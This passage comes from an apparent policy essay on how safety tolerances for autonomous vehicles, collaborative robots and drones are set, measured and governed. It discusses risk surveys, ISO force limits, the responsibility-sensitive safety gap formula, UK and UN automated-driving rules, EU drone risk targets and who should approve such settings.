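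The regulator would also have to decide what share of people must accept the risk. In South Korea, raising that share from 30% to 80% lowers the permitted death rate for self-driving vehicles by a factor of about 180. In China the factor is about 1,000. However, three of the four figures in the table's last row are lower than any risk that Liu and colleagues asked people to rate. The required share would itself be a tolerance, with a larger effect than any slack considered so far.

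None of the safety questions in these surveys mentioned how much longer trips would take with the extra safety. People naturally ask for a lot of safety when they don't have to give anything up for it, so their answers don't show what trade-off they would accept. Their behaviour suggests that they accept much more danger than they say. In South Korea, the actual rate of road deaths was about eight times the rate that half the respondents accepted for human drivers, and in China it was about 90 times. Liu and colleagues say that people tolerate these risks to get the benefits of driving.

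The American and British researchers asked whether respondents would ride in the vehicle or use it. They also didn't ask about people outside it, although a delivery vehicle's tolerance settings mostly affect pedestrians and other drivers, who have no say in which vehicle passes them.

Many respondents also don't know how dangerous the roads are. Suraci asked people to guess how many people were killed or seriously injured on UK roads in 2023. The official figure was 29,711, the average guess was 11,402, and 92% guessed too low. Someone who thinks the roads are less than half as dangerous as they are will misjudge what "as safe as a human driver" permits. People recognise the units in a published slack of one serious collision per million trips, but they can't tell whether it is strict without knowing the usual rate.

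Members of the public seem more comfortable judging how a vehicle behaves than judging collision rates. For the Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026), researchers held separate workshops for drivers and non-drivers in Leicester, Stirling and the Acle area of Norfolk. Participants described careful driving as anticipating hazards and choosing a suitable speed. They rarely mentioned casualty statistics and had a limited understanding of collision rates, although they sensed that these mattered. They also tended to assume that a careful and competent driver would have avoided any collision the researchers described, so a standard based on their judgements alone might permit no collisions at all.

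This favours rules with tolerances in metres and seconds, like those in the nuTonomy rulebooks, over rules with a slack on collision rates. But a person who can picture a gap of 1.0 metre beside a parked van may not know how many more people it would injure than a gap of 1.5 metres, which is what they most need to judge.

A single limit on danger may also fail to capture what people care about. Shariff and colleagues describe an experiment by Koehler and Gershoff in which people chose between a vaccine with a 2% chance of being ineffective and one with a 1% chance of being ineffective but also a 0.01% chance of causing harm. Participants chose the first. Some people may likewise object more to a collision that the vehicle's safety system causes than to one it fails to prevent, but both count equally toward a threshold on serious collisions.

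The surveys can still rule out some standards. Hardly anyone in the British survey would use a vehicle that was less safe than a careful driver, and most respondents wanted it to be safer than that. Setting a precise threshold also requires other evidence and a judgement about whose preferences count. The strictest standard is not necessarily the safest. In a RAND study cited by Shariff and colleagues, Kalra and Groves estimated that allowing automated vehicles once they are 10% safer than the average driver, instead of waiting for near-perfect ones, would save hundreds of thousands more lives over 30 years. Liu and colleagues say that their own figures are not meant for immediate regulatory use, and that how much risk is acceptable is a political matter.

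### Testing the formats directly

None of these studies compares a ranking and its tolerance with a weight for the same machine. Researchers could do so fairly cheaply, with the delivery vehicle's six policies as the material. They would randomly assign people to one of four descriptions:

| Group | Description of the vehicle |
|---|---|
| 1 | It treats one extra serious collision per million trips as equal to 3 extra minutes on every trip |
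| 2 | It puts safety first, and treats policies within 1.0 collisions per million trips of the safest as equally safe |
| 3 | It puts safety first, up to a limit of 2.0 collisions per million trips |
| 4 | It puts safety first |

Everyone would see the collision rate and travel time of all six policies and say which one they think the vehicle uses. The correct answer for the first three groups is C. The fourth group cannot know, so its answers would show what people take the phrase to mean when it comes without a number. If most of that group chose A, the safest policy, while the company was using C, the phrase would be misleading them in the way critics allege.

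The researchers would then tell the first group that the weight had fallen from 3 to 1, the second that the slack had risen to 3.0, and the third that the limit had risen to 4.0. Each change moves the vehicle from C to D and adds two serious collisions per million trips, and people who understand their setting should be able to say this. A further task would use the second and third routes from the earlier comparison, where the weight and the tolerances select different policies, to test whether people can also predict what a setting does on an unfamiliar road.

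If 60% of people answered correctly with one format and 70% with another, the researchers would need about 360 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They should repeat the test with engineers and regulators, who can learn to read a weight and would do most of the auditing.

The same experiment could help decide between the two interpretations of Tetlock's results. Participants would rate how acceptable the vehicle is, learn the implied trade-off in hours of driving per collision, and rate the vehicle again. If people in the second and third groups approved at first but then objected as strongly as the first group, they would have approved because the ranking hid the trade-off. If they still preferred the threshold after seeing the trade-off, particularly after learning how each setting behaves on the third route, that would be evidence that they value the limit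 itself.

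## Laws and standards: who sets the tolerance, and who should

Surveys can rule out some tolerances but cannot pick one, so some person or body has to choose. Who chooses depends on the machine. One committee has set force limits in newtons for factory robots that touch workers. Another has listed the assumptions an automated car must make about surrounding traffic, without giving their values. British and United Nations rules describe the required safety of automated vehicles in words, while European aviation authorities start from a permitted number of deaths per hour of drone flight.

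### Factory robots: limits in newtons

Collaborative robots work beside people, often without a safety fence. Many rely on power and force limiting, which lets the robot touch a worker but not press or strike too hard. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published limits for this contact in 2016, in the technical specification ISO/TS 15066. According to IBF Solutions, ISO has now moved the content into ISO 10218-2, its standard for robot installations, revised in 2025.

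ISO's pressure limits come from an experiment at the University of Mainz. Researchers pressed on 29 points of the body in 100 healthy adults until each person said it was starting to hurt. For each point, ISO set the limit at the 75th percentile of the recorded values, so about three-quarters of the subjects had begun to feel pain at or below it. A stricter committee could have chosen the 25th percentile from the same data, so the percentile is itself a tolerance. ISO warned in the specification that the values came from a single study and that later research might change them.

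For the chest, the force limit is 140 newtons if the robot clamps the person and 280 in a brief impact. The specification turns a force into a speed by treating the body as a spring:

v = F / √(μk).

F is the permitted force, and k is the stiffness of the body part. μ combines the moving masses of the robot and the person, with 1/μ equal to the sum of their reciprocals. ISO gives the chest a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre and a mass of 40 kg. If the robot's moving mass is 10 kg, μ is 8 kg and the robot may approach the chest at 0.63 metres per second. Halving the permitted force would halve the permitted speed, so a factory can work out how much production time it would lose under a stricter limit.

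A force limit also depends on the control system that enforces it. IBF Solutions reports that one class of robot usually needs only control systems rated PL b. Under ISO's standard for machine controls, that rating permits between 3 and 10 dangerous failures per million hours, so the permitted failure rate is a second tolerance in addition to the force limit. The Robot Report notes that the 2025 revision also covers cybersecurity where it affects robot safety, which is relevant here because an intruder who can change a force limit in effect sets the tolerance.

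In Europe the standard is formally optional. CEN (2025), the European standards body, calls it "one voluntary means" of meeting machinery law. Once the EU cites the standard in its Official Journal, a company that follows it can presume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A company that prefers other limits has to show by other means that its robot is safe.

These limits protect workers, not the public. ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2016) excluded non-industrial robots, and ISO's *Robotics* (2025), on the design of industrial robots, excludes service robots and consumer products that the public can access. A delivery robot on a pavement falls outside both. Data from the Mainz subjects would also be a poor guide to how hard such a robot may hit a child.

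### Gaps between cars: named quantities without values

In 2017 Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, a company that makes driving systems, published the responsibility-sensitive safety model. It defines what an automated car must do to avoid causing a collision, given assumptions about how badly others might behave. For a car following another, the model gives a minimum gap:

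d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − w² / 2B.

Here v is the speed of the following car and w is the speed of the car ahead. The following car takes a time ρ to respond, during which it might accelerate at up to a, and then brakes at b or harder. The car ahead might brake as hard as B. If the gap is at least d, the following car can stop in time even in this worst case.

How safe the rule is depends on the values of its parameters. Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (45 mph), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2 m/s² and b = 4 m/s². The last column assumes every car is five metres long and keeps exactly the minimum gap.

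| Hardest braking assumed for the car ahead | Minimum gap | Cars per hour in one lane |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 32.0 m | 1,944 |
| 8 m/s² | 40.4 m | 1,587 |
| 10 m/s² | 45.4 m | 1,429 |

Setting the assumed maximum braking of the vehicle ahead at 6 m/s² instead of 8 m/s² lets about 22% more cars through, but a car that follows this rule may hit a vehicle that brakes at 8 m/s². Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wrote that regulation should determine the parameters.

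The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) took up part of this task in IEEE 2846-2022. The standard sets out which assumptions about other road users a manufacturer must consider in a range of traffic scenarios, but does not set their values. *WG*, the working group's account of its projects, gives the criterion as "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour. A later guide, IEEE 3321-2024, describes ways to find values or ranges for different performance targets. IEEE 2846-2022 does not cover errors in perception and prediction, and IEEE states that the standard does not guarantee the safety of the whole system.

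Leaving the values open makes sense because cars brake less sharply on ice than on dry asphalt. But a manufacturer that assumes braking of at most 8 m/s² is treating harder braking as too unusual to count, much as Martin Smith would let a driver ignore abnormal outcomes. Two companies can consider the same list of assumptions, choose different values, and keep gaps of 32 and 45 metres. An inspector could at least discover the difference by measuring the gaps.

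### "Careful and competent": a target in words

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the Secretary of State for Transport to prepare a statement of safety principles. The principles must be designed to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make roads safer overall. The minister must have particular regard to the statement when deciding whether a vehicle may drive itself on public roads, and must publish a yearly report on how the authorised vehicles perform.

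The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation opened in June, contains the draft statement. The Act allows a standard higher than careful and competent, but the department proposes one equivalent to it. It argues that nobody has defined a higher standard in measurable terms, and that setting one would add to international requirements and so delay the safety benefits. In an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents supported the careful and competent standard and 39% opposed it.

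The department also decided against a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. Early fleets would be too small to produce statistically significant results, collision records are unreliable in some police areas, and the figures would arrive only after the minister had authorised the vehicles. These are serious difficulties. For example, distinguishing 1.0 from 2.0 serious collisions per million trips takes about 11.5 million trips with each policy, as calculated earlier.

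However, the same lack of data makes it hard to show that a vehicle is as safe as a careful human driver. The department's solution is to test behaviour, assuming that vehicles which drive like careful and competent people will have similar safety outcomes. That assumption may be wrong for a machine that drives smoothly but occasionally fails to see someone. The annual monitoring is supposed to catch such failures, but it will rely on data that the department considers too limited for a numerical target.

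The draft contains ten unranked principles, including obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards and interacting safely with vulnerable road users. If a car can avoid harm only by crossing a solid line, the principles on traffic law and hazards conflict. A rulebook would settle that conflict in advance. techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, from the British technology trade body, supports the behavioural approach and asks for the principles "to be applied flexibly", in proportion and in context. That would leave much of the ranking to whoever assesses the vehicle.

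Another principle is that designers should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". This sets a tolerance for how risk is distributed, which neither λ nor δ does. Nobody has yet specified how large an increase is disproportionate.

Officials already interpret "careful and competent" differently. The two British agencies that test drivers and approve vehicles have adapted the framework driving examiners use. The Dutch vehicle authority compares an automated lane-keeping system with a driver good enough to be admitted to examiner training, which sounds like a stricter standard.

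The United Nations regulation on automated driving, draft Regulation 185, uses nearly the same words. Delegates voted for it in June 2026. According to the formal notice to governments dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026), it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months, so it cannot take effect before the end of January 2027.

The regulation requires manufacturers to run audited safety management systems and to monitor their vehicles after sale, as UN News (2026) reports. They must also show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. According to the meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely more on these processes than on strict pass-or-fail tests. A British proposal of May 2026, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), would have the manufacturer explain how it determines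 and applies the "competent and careful" level. It would allow different approaches, including comparison with a model driver and a check of behaviours, so the manufacturer would choose the measure and the authority would judge the explanation.

One country's judgement could affect many others. The rules will be part of two treaties, and under the older one, a vehicle from one member country can go on sale in the others without further checks, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Manufacturers would have a reason to apply in the country whose officials interpret the rules most leniently.

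### Drones over Europe: a target rate

Aviation authorities are more used to numerical limits. Some drone flights in the EU are too risky for the lightest rules but do not need full aircraft certification. For these, the operator usually applies to the national aviation authority with a Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). JARUS, a group of experts from national aviation authorities, wrote the method, and the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, accepts it as a way to comply with EU law. SORA's target is no more than one death on the ground per million flight hours.

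Operators do not have to prove that rate from crash records, which would take many millions of hours. The method sorts flights by the size and speed of the drone and by how many people live below, and demands more reliability as the possible harm grows. In simplified form, the reasoning is

deaths per hour = crashes per hour × people per square metre × lethal area.

Suppose a falling drone would kill anyone within an area of 8 square metres. Over a suburb with 500 people per square kilometre, an average crash would kill 0.004 people, so the target allows one crash every 4,000 flight hours. Over a district with 5,000 people per square kilometre, it allows one every 40,000 hours. The operator can meet the target with a more reliable drone or a route over fewer people. Anyone can follow this reasoning. The figures are illustrative, and SORA itself uses broad bands and gives credit for safety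 measures.

The target limits deaths per flight hour, not total deaths. If 1,000 drones each flew ten hours a day over a city, they would fly 3.65 million hours a year, and their operators could all meet the target while killing three or four people annually. An hourly limit also favours slow drones, because one that takes 30 minutes to make a delivery may impose twice the risk per parcel of one that takes 15 and still meet the target. JARUS based the target on crewed aviation, so it reflects the risk tolerated there and not what the people under the drones have agreed to.

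The arrangements differ in who can alter the number, and how easily:

| Machine | Who sets the limit | Unit | Main evidence | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborative robot | ISO committee, subject to a vote of national standards bodies | Newtons, and newtons per square centimetre | Pain thresholds of 100 adults | ISO, when it revises the standard |
| Automated car, assumed behaviour of others | IEEE group names the quantities, manufacturer picks the values | Seconds and m/s² | Studies of how road users move | Manufacturer |
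| Automated vehicle in Britain | Secretary of State, with Parliament's approval | None | Behaviour tests and safety documents | Secretary of State and Parliament |
| Automated vehicle under UN rules | Member countries, with manufacturers applying the words | None | Audits, safety case and monitoring | Member countries, while manufacturers can propose a new reading |
| Drone in the EU | JARUS and EASA | Deaths per flight hour | Comparison with crewed aviation, crash models | JARUS and EASA |

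### When bystanders bear the danger

Wray and colleagues set their route planner's slack according to the driver's state. An alert driver who accepts ten seconds of slack gives up only her own time, and nobody else has a strong claim to decide that for her.

Even in this example, other people are affected. For a tired driver, the planner favours self-driving roads, which in the model have speed limits of at least 30 mph. This probably protects pedestrians from a drowsy driver, but it also moves the car onto different streets. The planner measures only the driver's time and fatigue, so it cannot account for the risk to people on those streets.

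For the delivery vehicle, the people who benefit are almost entirely separate from the people at risk. Policy C saves four minutes per trip compared with B, which benefits the company and its customers, but people along the route bear most of the additional 0.8 serious collisions per million trips. Unlike a slack on one's own time, which expresses a preference, a slack on collisions gives permission to endanger others, so someone who gains from that permission should not be the only person to grant it.

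In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr compared accident statistics with estimated benefits and concluded that the public accepts about 1,000 times more risk from voluntary activities than from involuntary ones with similar benefits. The factor of 1,000 is doubtful because Starr inferred acceptance from what people put up with, and they may have had no choice. But if he was even roughly right, we can't use the risk a passenger accepts to decide how much risk a cyclist beside the car should have to bear.

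This leaves the passenger with a limited role. A passenger can reasonably choose a gentle or a brisk ride, or a shorter or a smoother trip, as long as the choice does not change the risk to people outside the car. A driving profile that raises the car's speed does change that risk, so a passenger who selects it is also choosing for those people.

### Expertise, interest and consent

The case for experts rests partly on consistency. In *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993), Stephen Breyer, then a federal judge, argued that public alarm leads regulators to spend enormous sums on small risks while neglecting larger ones. He proposed a small, insulated group of experienced officials to set priorities across agencies. The delivery company's slack of 1.0 is similarly inconsistent, since it implies that avoiding a collision is worth very different amounts on different roads. People at a public meeting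 about one road would be unlikely to notice this.

The philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette took the opposing view in *Risk and Rationality* (1991). She argued that whether a risk is acceptable is partly an ethical judgement, so technical training gives experts no special authority over it, and those exposed to the risk should have a say. In the delivery vehicle's table of policies, engineers are the right people to estimate that policy C has 2.0 collisions per million trips and takes 20 minutes, but that skill does not qualify them to choose C over B on behalf of the neighbourhood.

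Developers know their machines best and can act fastest. Waymo sent out its school-bus update within weeks of finding the fault, whereas the UN regulation, by the Canadian delegate's account, followed a decade of meetings. But developers also keep the income from faster trips. The American truckers' association OOIDA, quoted in Land Line's *Feds pave the way for more driverless vehicles* (2026), asked for rigorous oversight instead of "assumptions or unverified assurances from industry". Truckers have an interest too, since driverless lorries threaten their jobs, but that has no bearing on whether the assurances have been verified.

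Standards committees include several companies, so a standard is less likely to suit just one of them. It is less clear that the committees balance industry's interests against everyone else's. IEEE (2022), a status report on the car standard, thanks the departing chair, who was taking a new post at Intel, Mobileye's parent company. Waymo and Uber employees took over as acting chair and secretary. This doesn't show that they bent the standard, and few people outside such companies know enough to write one. But a committee led by manufacturers produced a standard that lets manufacturers choose the values, and a pedestrian could fairly ask who argued for setting them in the standard itself.

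Regulators have a public mandate, but they depend on developers for evidence. The Department for Transport's main figures on the safety of automated vehicles come from Waymo's peer-reviewed research and an insurance study that used Waymo's data. Regulators often also have to help the industry grow. In 2026 the US regulator, NHTSA, proposed dropping the requirement for a manual brake pedal in driverless vehicles, while planning tests of how they behave. Stillman's *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior* reports that NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, told Bloomberg that manufacturers should be able to "know with certainty" whether a vehicle complies. That is a good reason to set a numerical limit, which would also let the public know whether a vehicle complies. NHTSA is paying $5 million towards a three-year partnership with an industry consortium to gather data and develop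 the standard.

Nobody can ask every pedestrian for consent, and giving each one a veto would keep all vehicles off the road. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), Sven Ove Hansson proposed instead that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Traffic may pass this test if drivers and pedestrians all benefit from deliveries and ambulances. The test is harder to meet on a street where vehicles go through all day to serve customers elsewhere.

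Public consultation is a weak form of consent, partly because few people take part. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) summarises the 80 responses to its 2025 call for evidence. Eleven came from safety and road user groups, seven from developers or manufacturers and seven from trade bodies, so industry did not dominate by numbers. No disability group replied, although disabled pedestrians are among those most at risk. Some respondents objected that the approach relied on manufacturers' own safety cases without enough independent scrutiny, and a few wanted more democratic control.

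The wording of a principle can also favour one side. In *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport And Centre For Connected And Autonomous*, the lawyers Clinch and Chamberlayne say their firm told the later consultation that being "considerate around" vulnerable people sounds weaker than the careful and competent standard, and that vehicles should have to minimise risk, not just seek to minimise it. Stronger wording would help, but a court or regulator would still have to decide how much delay a vehicle must accept to minimise a risk.

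The decision should be divided among several groups. Developers should estimate what each policy does, standards committees should define how to measure it, and a regulator should set the outer limit after hearing from the people exposed to the risk. Elected politicians should be able to overrule the regulator. A regulator that approves a ranking of rules should also approve the numbers in those rules, such as the minimum gap to a parked van. Censi and colleagues would let the car learn that gap from local driving.

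The regulator could let a developer make its vehicles safer at any time but require approval before it makes them more dangerous, which would keep the developer's advantage in speed. The developer would have to judge each change by its effect on injuries, because tightening one setting can worsen another hazard. For example, a car that brakes earlier for possible obstacles may get hit from behind more often.

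### What a record should contain

Regulators can enforce such a division of powers only if they can see the settings. The UN regulation already requires a structured safety case with claims, arguments and evidence, and the British Act makes it an offence for regulated companies to give false or misleading safety information. The safety case could include a short record of each tolerance.

The record should state whether the tolerance applies to a decision, a trip or the whole fleet. A reader who mistook a per-decision figure for a per-trip one would badly misjudge the risk. The record should also give the rate at which the setting implicitly trades safety against other goals, a sensitivity curve showing what nearby settings would do, the name of a person responsible for the setting, and a log of every change. Policy C could have either of these records. The names, dates and trip counts are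 illustrative.

| Entry | Slack | Penalty weight |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | δ = 1.0 | λ = 3 |
| Unit | Serious collisions per million trips above the safest policy | Extra minutes per trip equal to one more serious collision per million trips |
| Scope | Average over all trips on the first route, for a vehicle that must make the trip | The same |
| Options compared | A to F, of which A is safest at 1.0 | A to F |
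| Expected result | 2.0 collisions per million trips, 20 minutes | The same |
| Evidence for the collision rate | 20 collisions in 10 million trips, 95% interval 1.2 to 3.1 per million | The same |
| Price of one collision | 25,000 to 83,333 hours, implied | 50,000 hours, stated |
| Limit on danger | 2.0, moves with the safest policy | None |
| Sensitivity | 0.2 gives B (1.2 collisions, 24 minutes), 2.0 gives F (3.0, 19), 3.0 gives D (4.0, 17) | Above 5 gives B or A, below 1.5 gives D or E |
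| Owner | J. Patel, director of vehicle safety | The same |
| Latest change | 2 March: raised from 0.2 to 1.0, B replaced by C | 2 March: lowered from 6 to 3, B replaced by C |
| Effect per 10 million trips | 8 more serious collisions, 667,000 fewer hours | The same |
| Reason and approval | Faster deliveries, approved by the regulator on 20 February | The same |

The last rows are probably the most useful to an outsider. "Slack raised to 1.0" and "weight lowered to 3" both sound like technical adjustments, but the last rows list eight additional serious collisions, which a named person has to sign for.

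The sensitivity entry also shows a weakness that the slack alone would not. Policy C is exactly 1.0 above the safest policy, the most the slack allows, so if new data raised its estimated rate from 2.0 to 2.1, the vehicle would go back to B and each trip would take four minutes longer. A slack of 1.5 would select C on the current figures and leave some room for the estimate to rise. With the weight of 3, the vehicle would still choose C at 2.1 collisions, because C's total would rise only to 26.3, below B's 27.6.

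A company that uses a slack should update its record whenever the list of options changes, because a new, safer policy moves the limit. A company that uses a weight should report the resulting collision rate for every route, because a weight sets no upper limit on that rate.

Public bodies already document the weights they give to safety. The US Department of Transportation publishes the value it places on preventing one death, recently around $13 million, which it uses to assess projects and rules, and explains how it arrived at the figure. Officials update it openly, even though Tetlock found that people get angry when someone puts a price on a life. When a training program adjusts the weight itself, as LexiSafe does, the company can record the limit it chose, the final weight and the measured collision rate for each software release.
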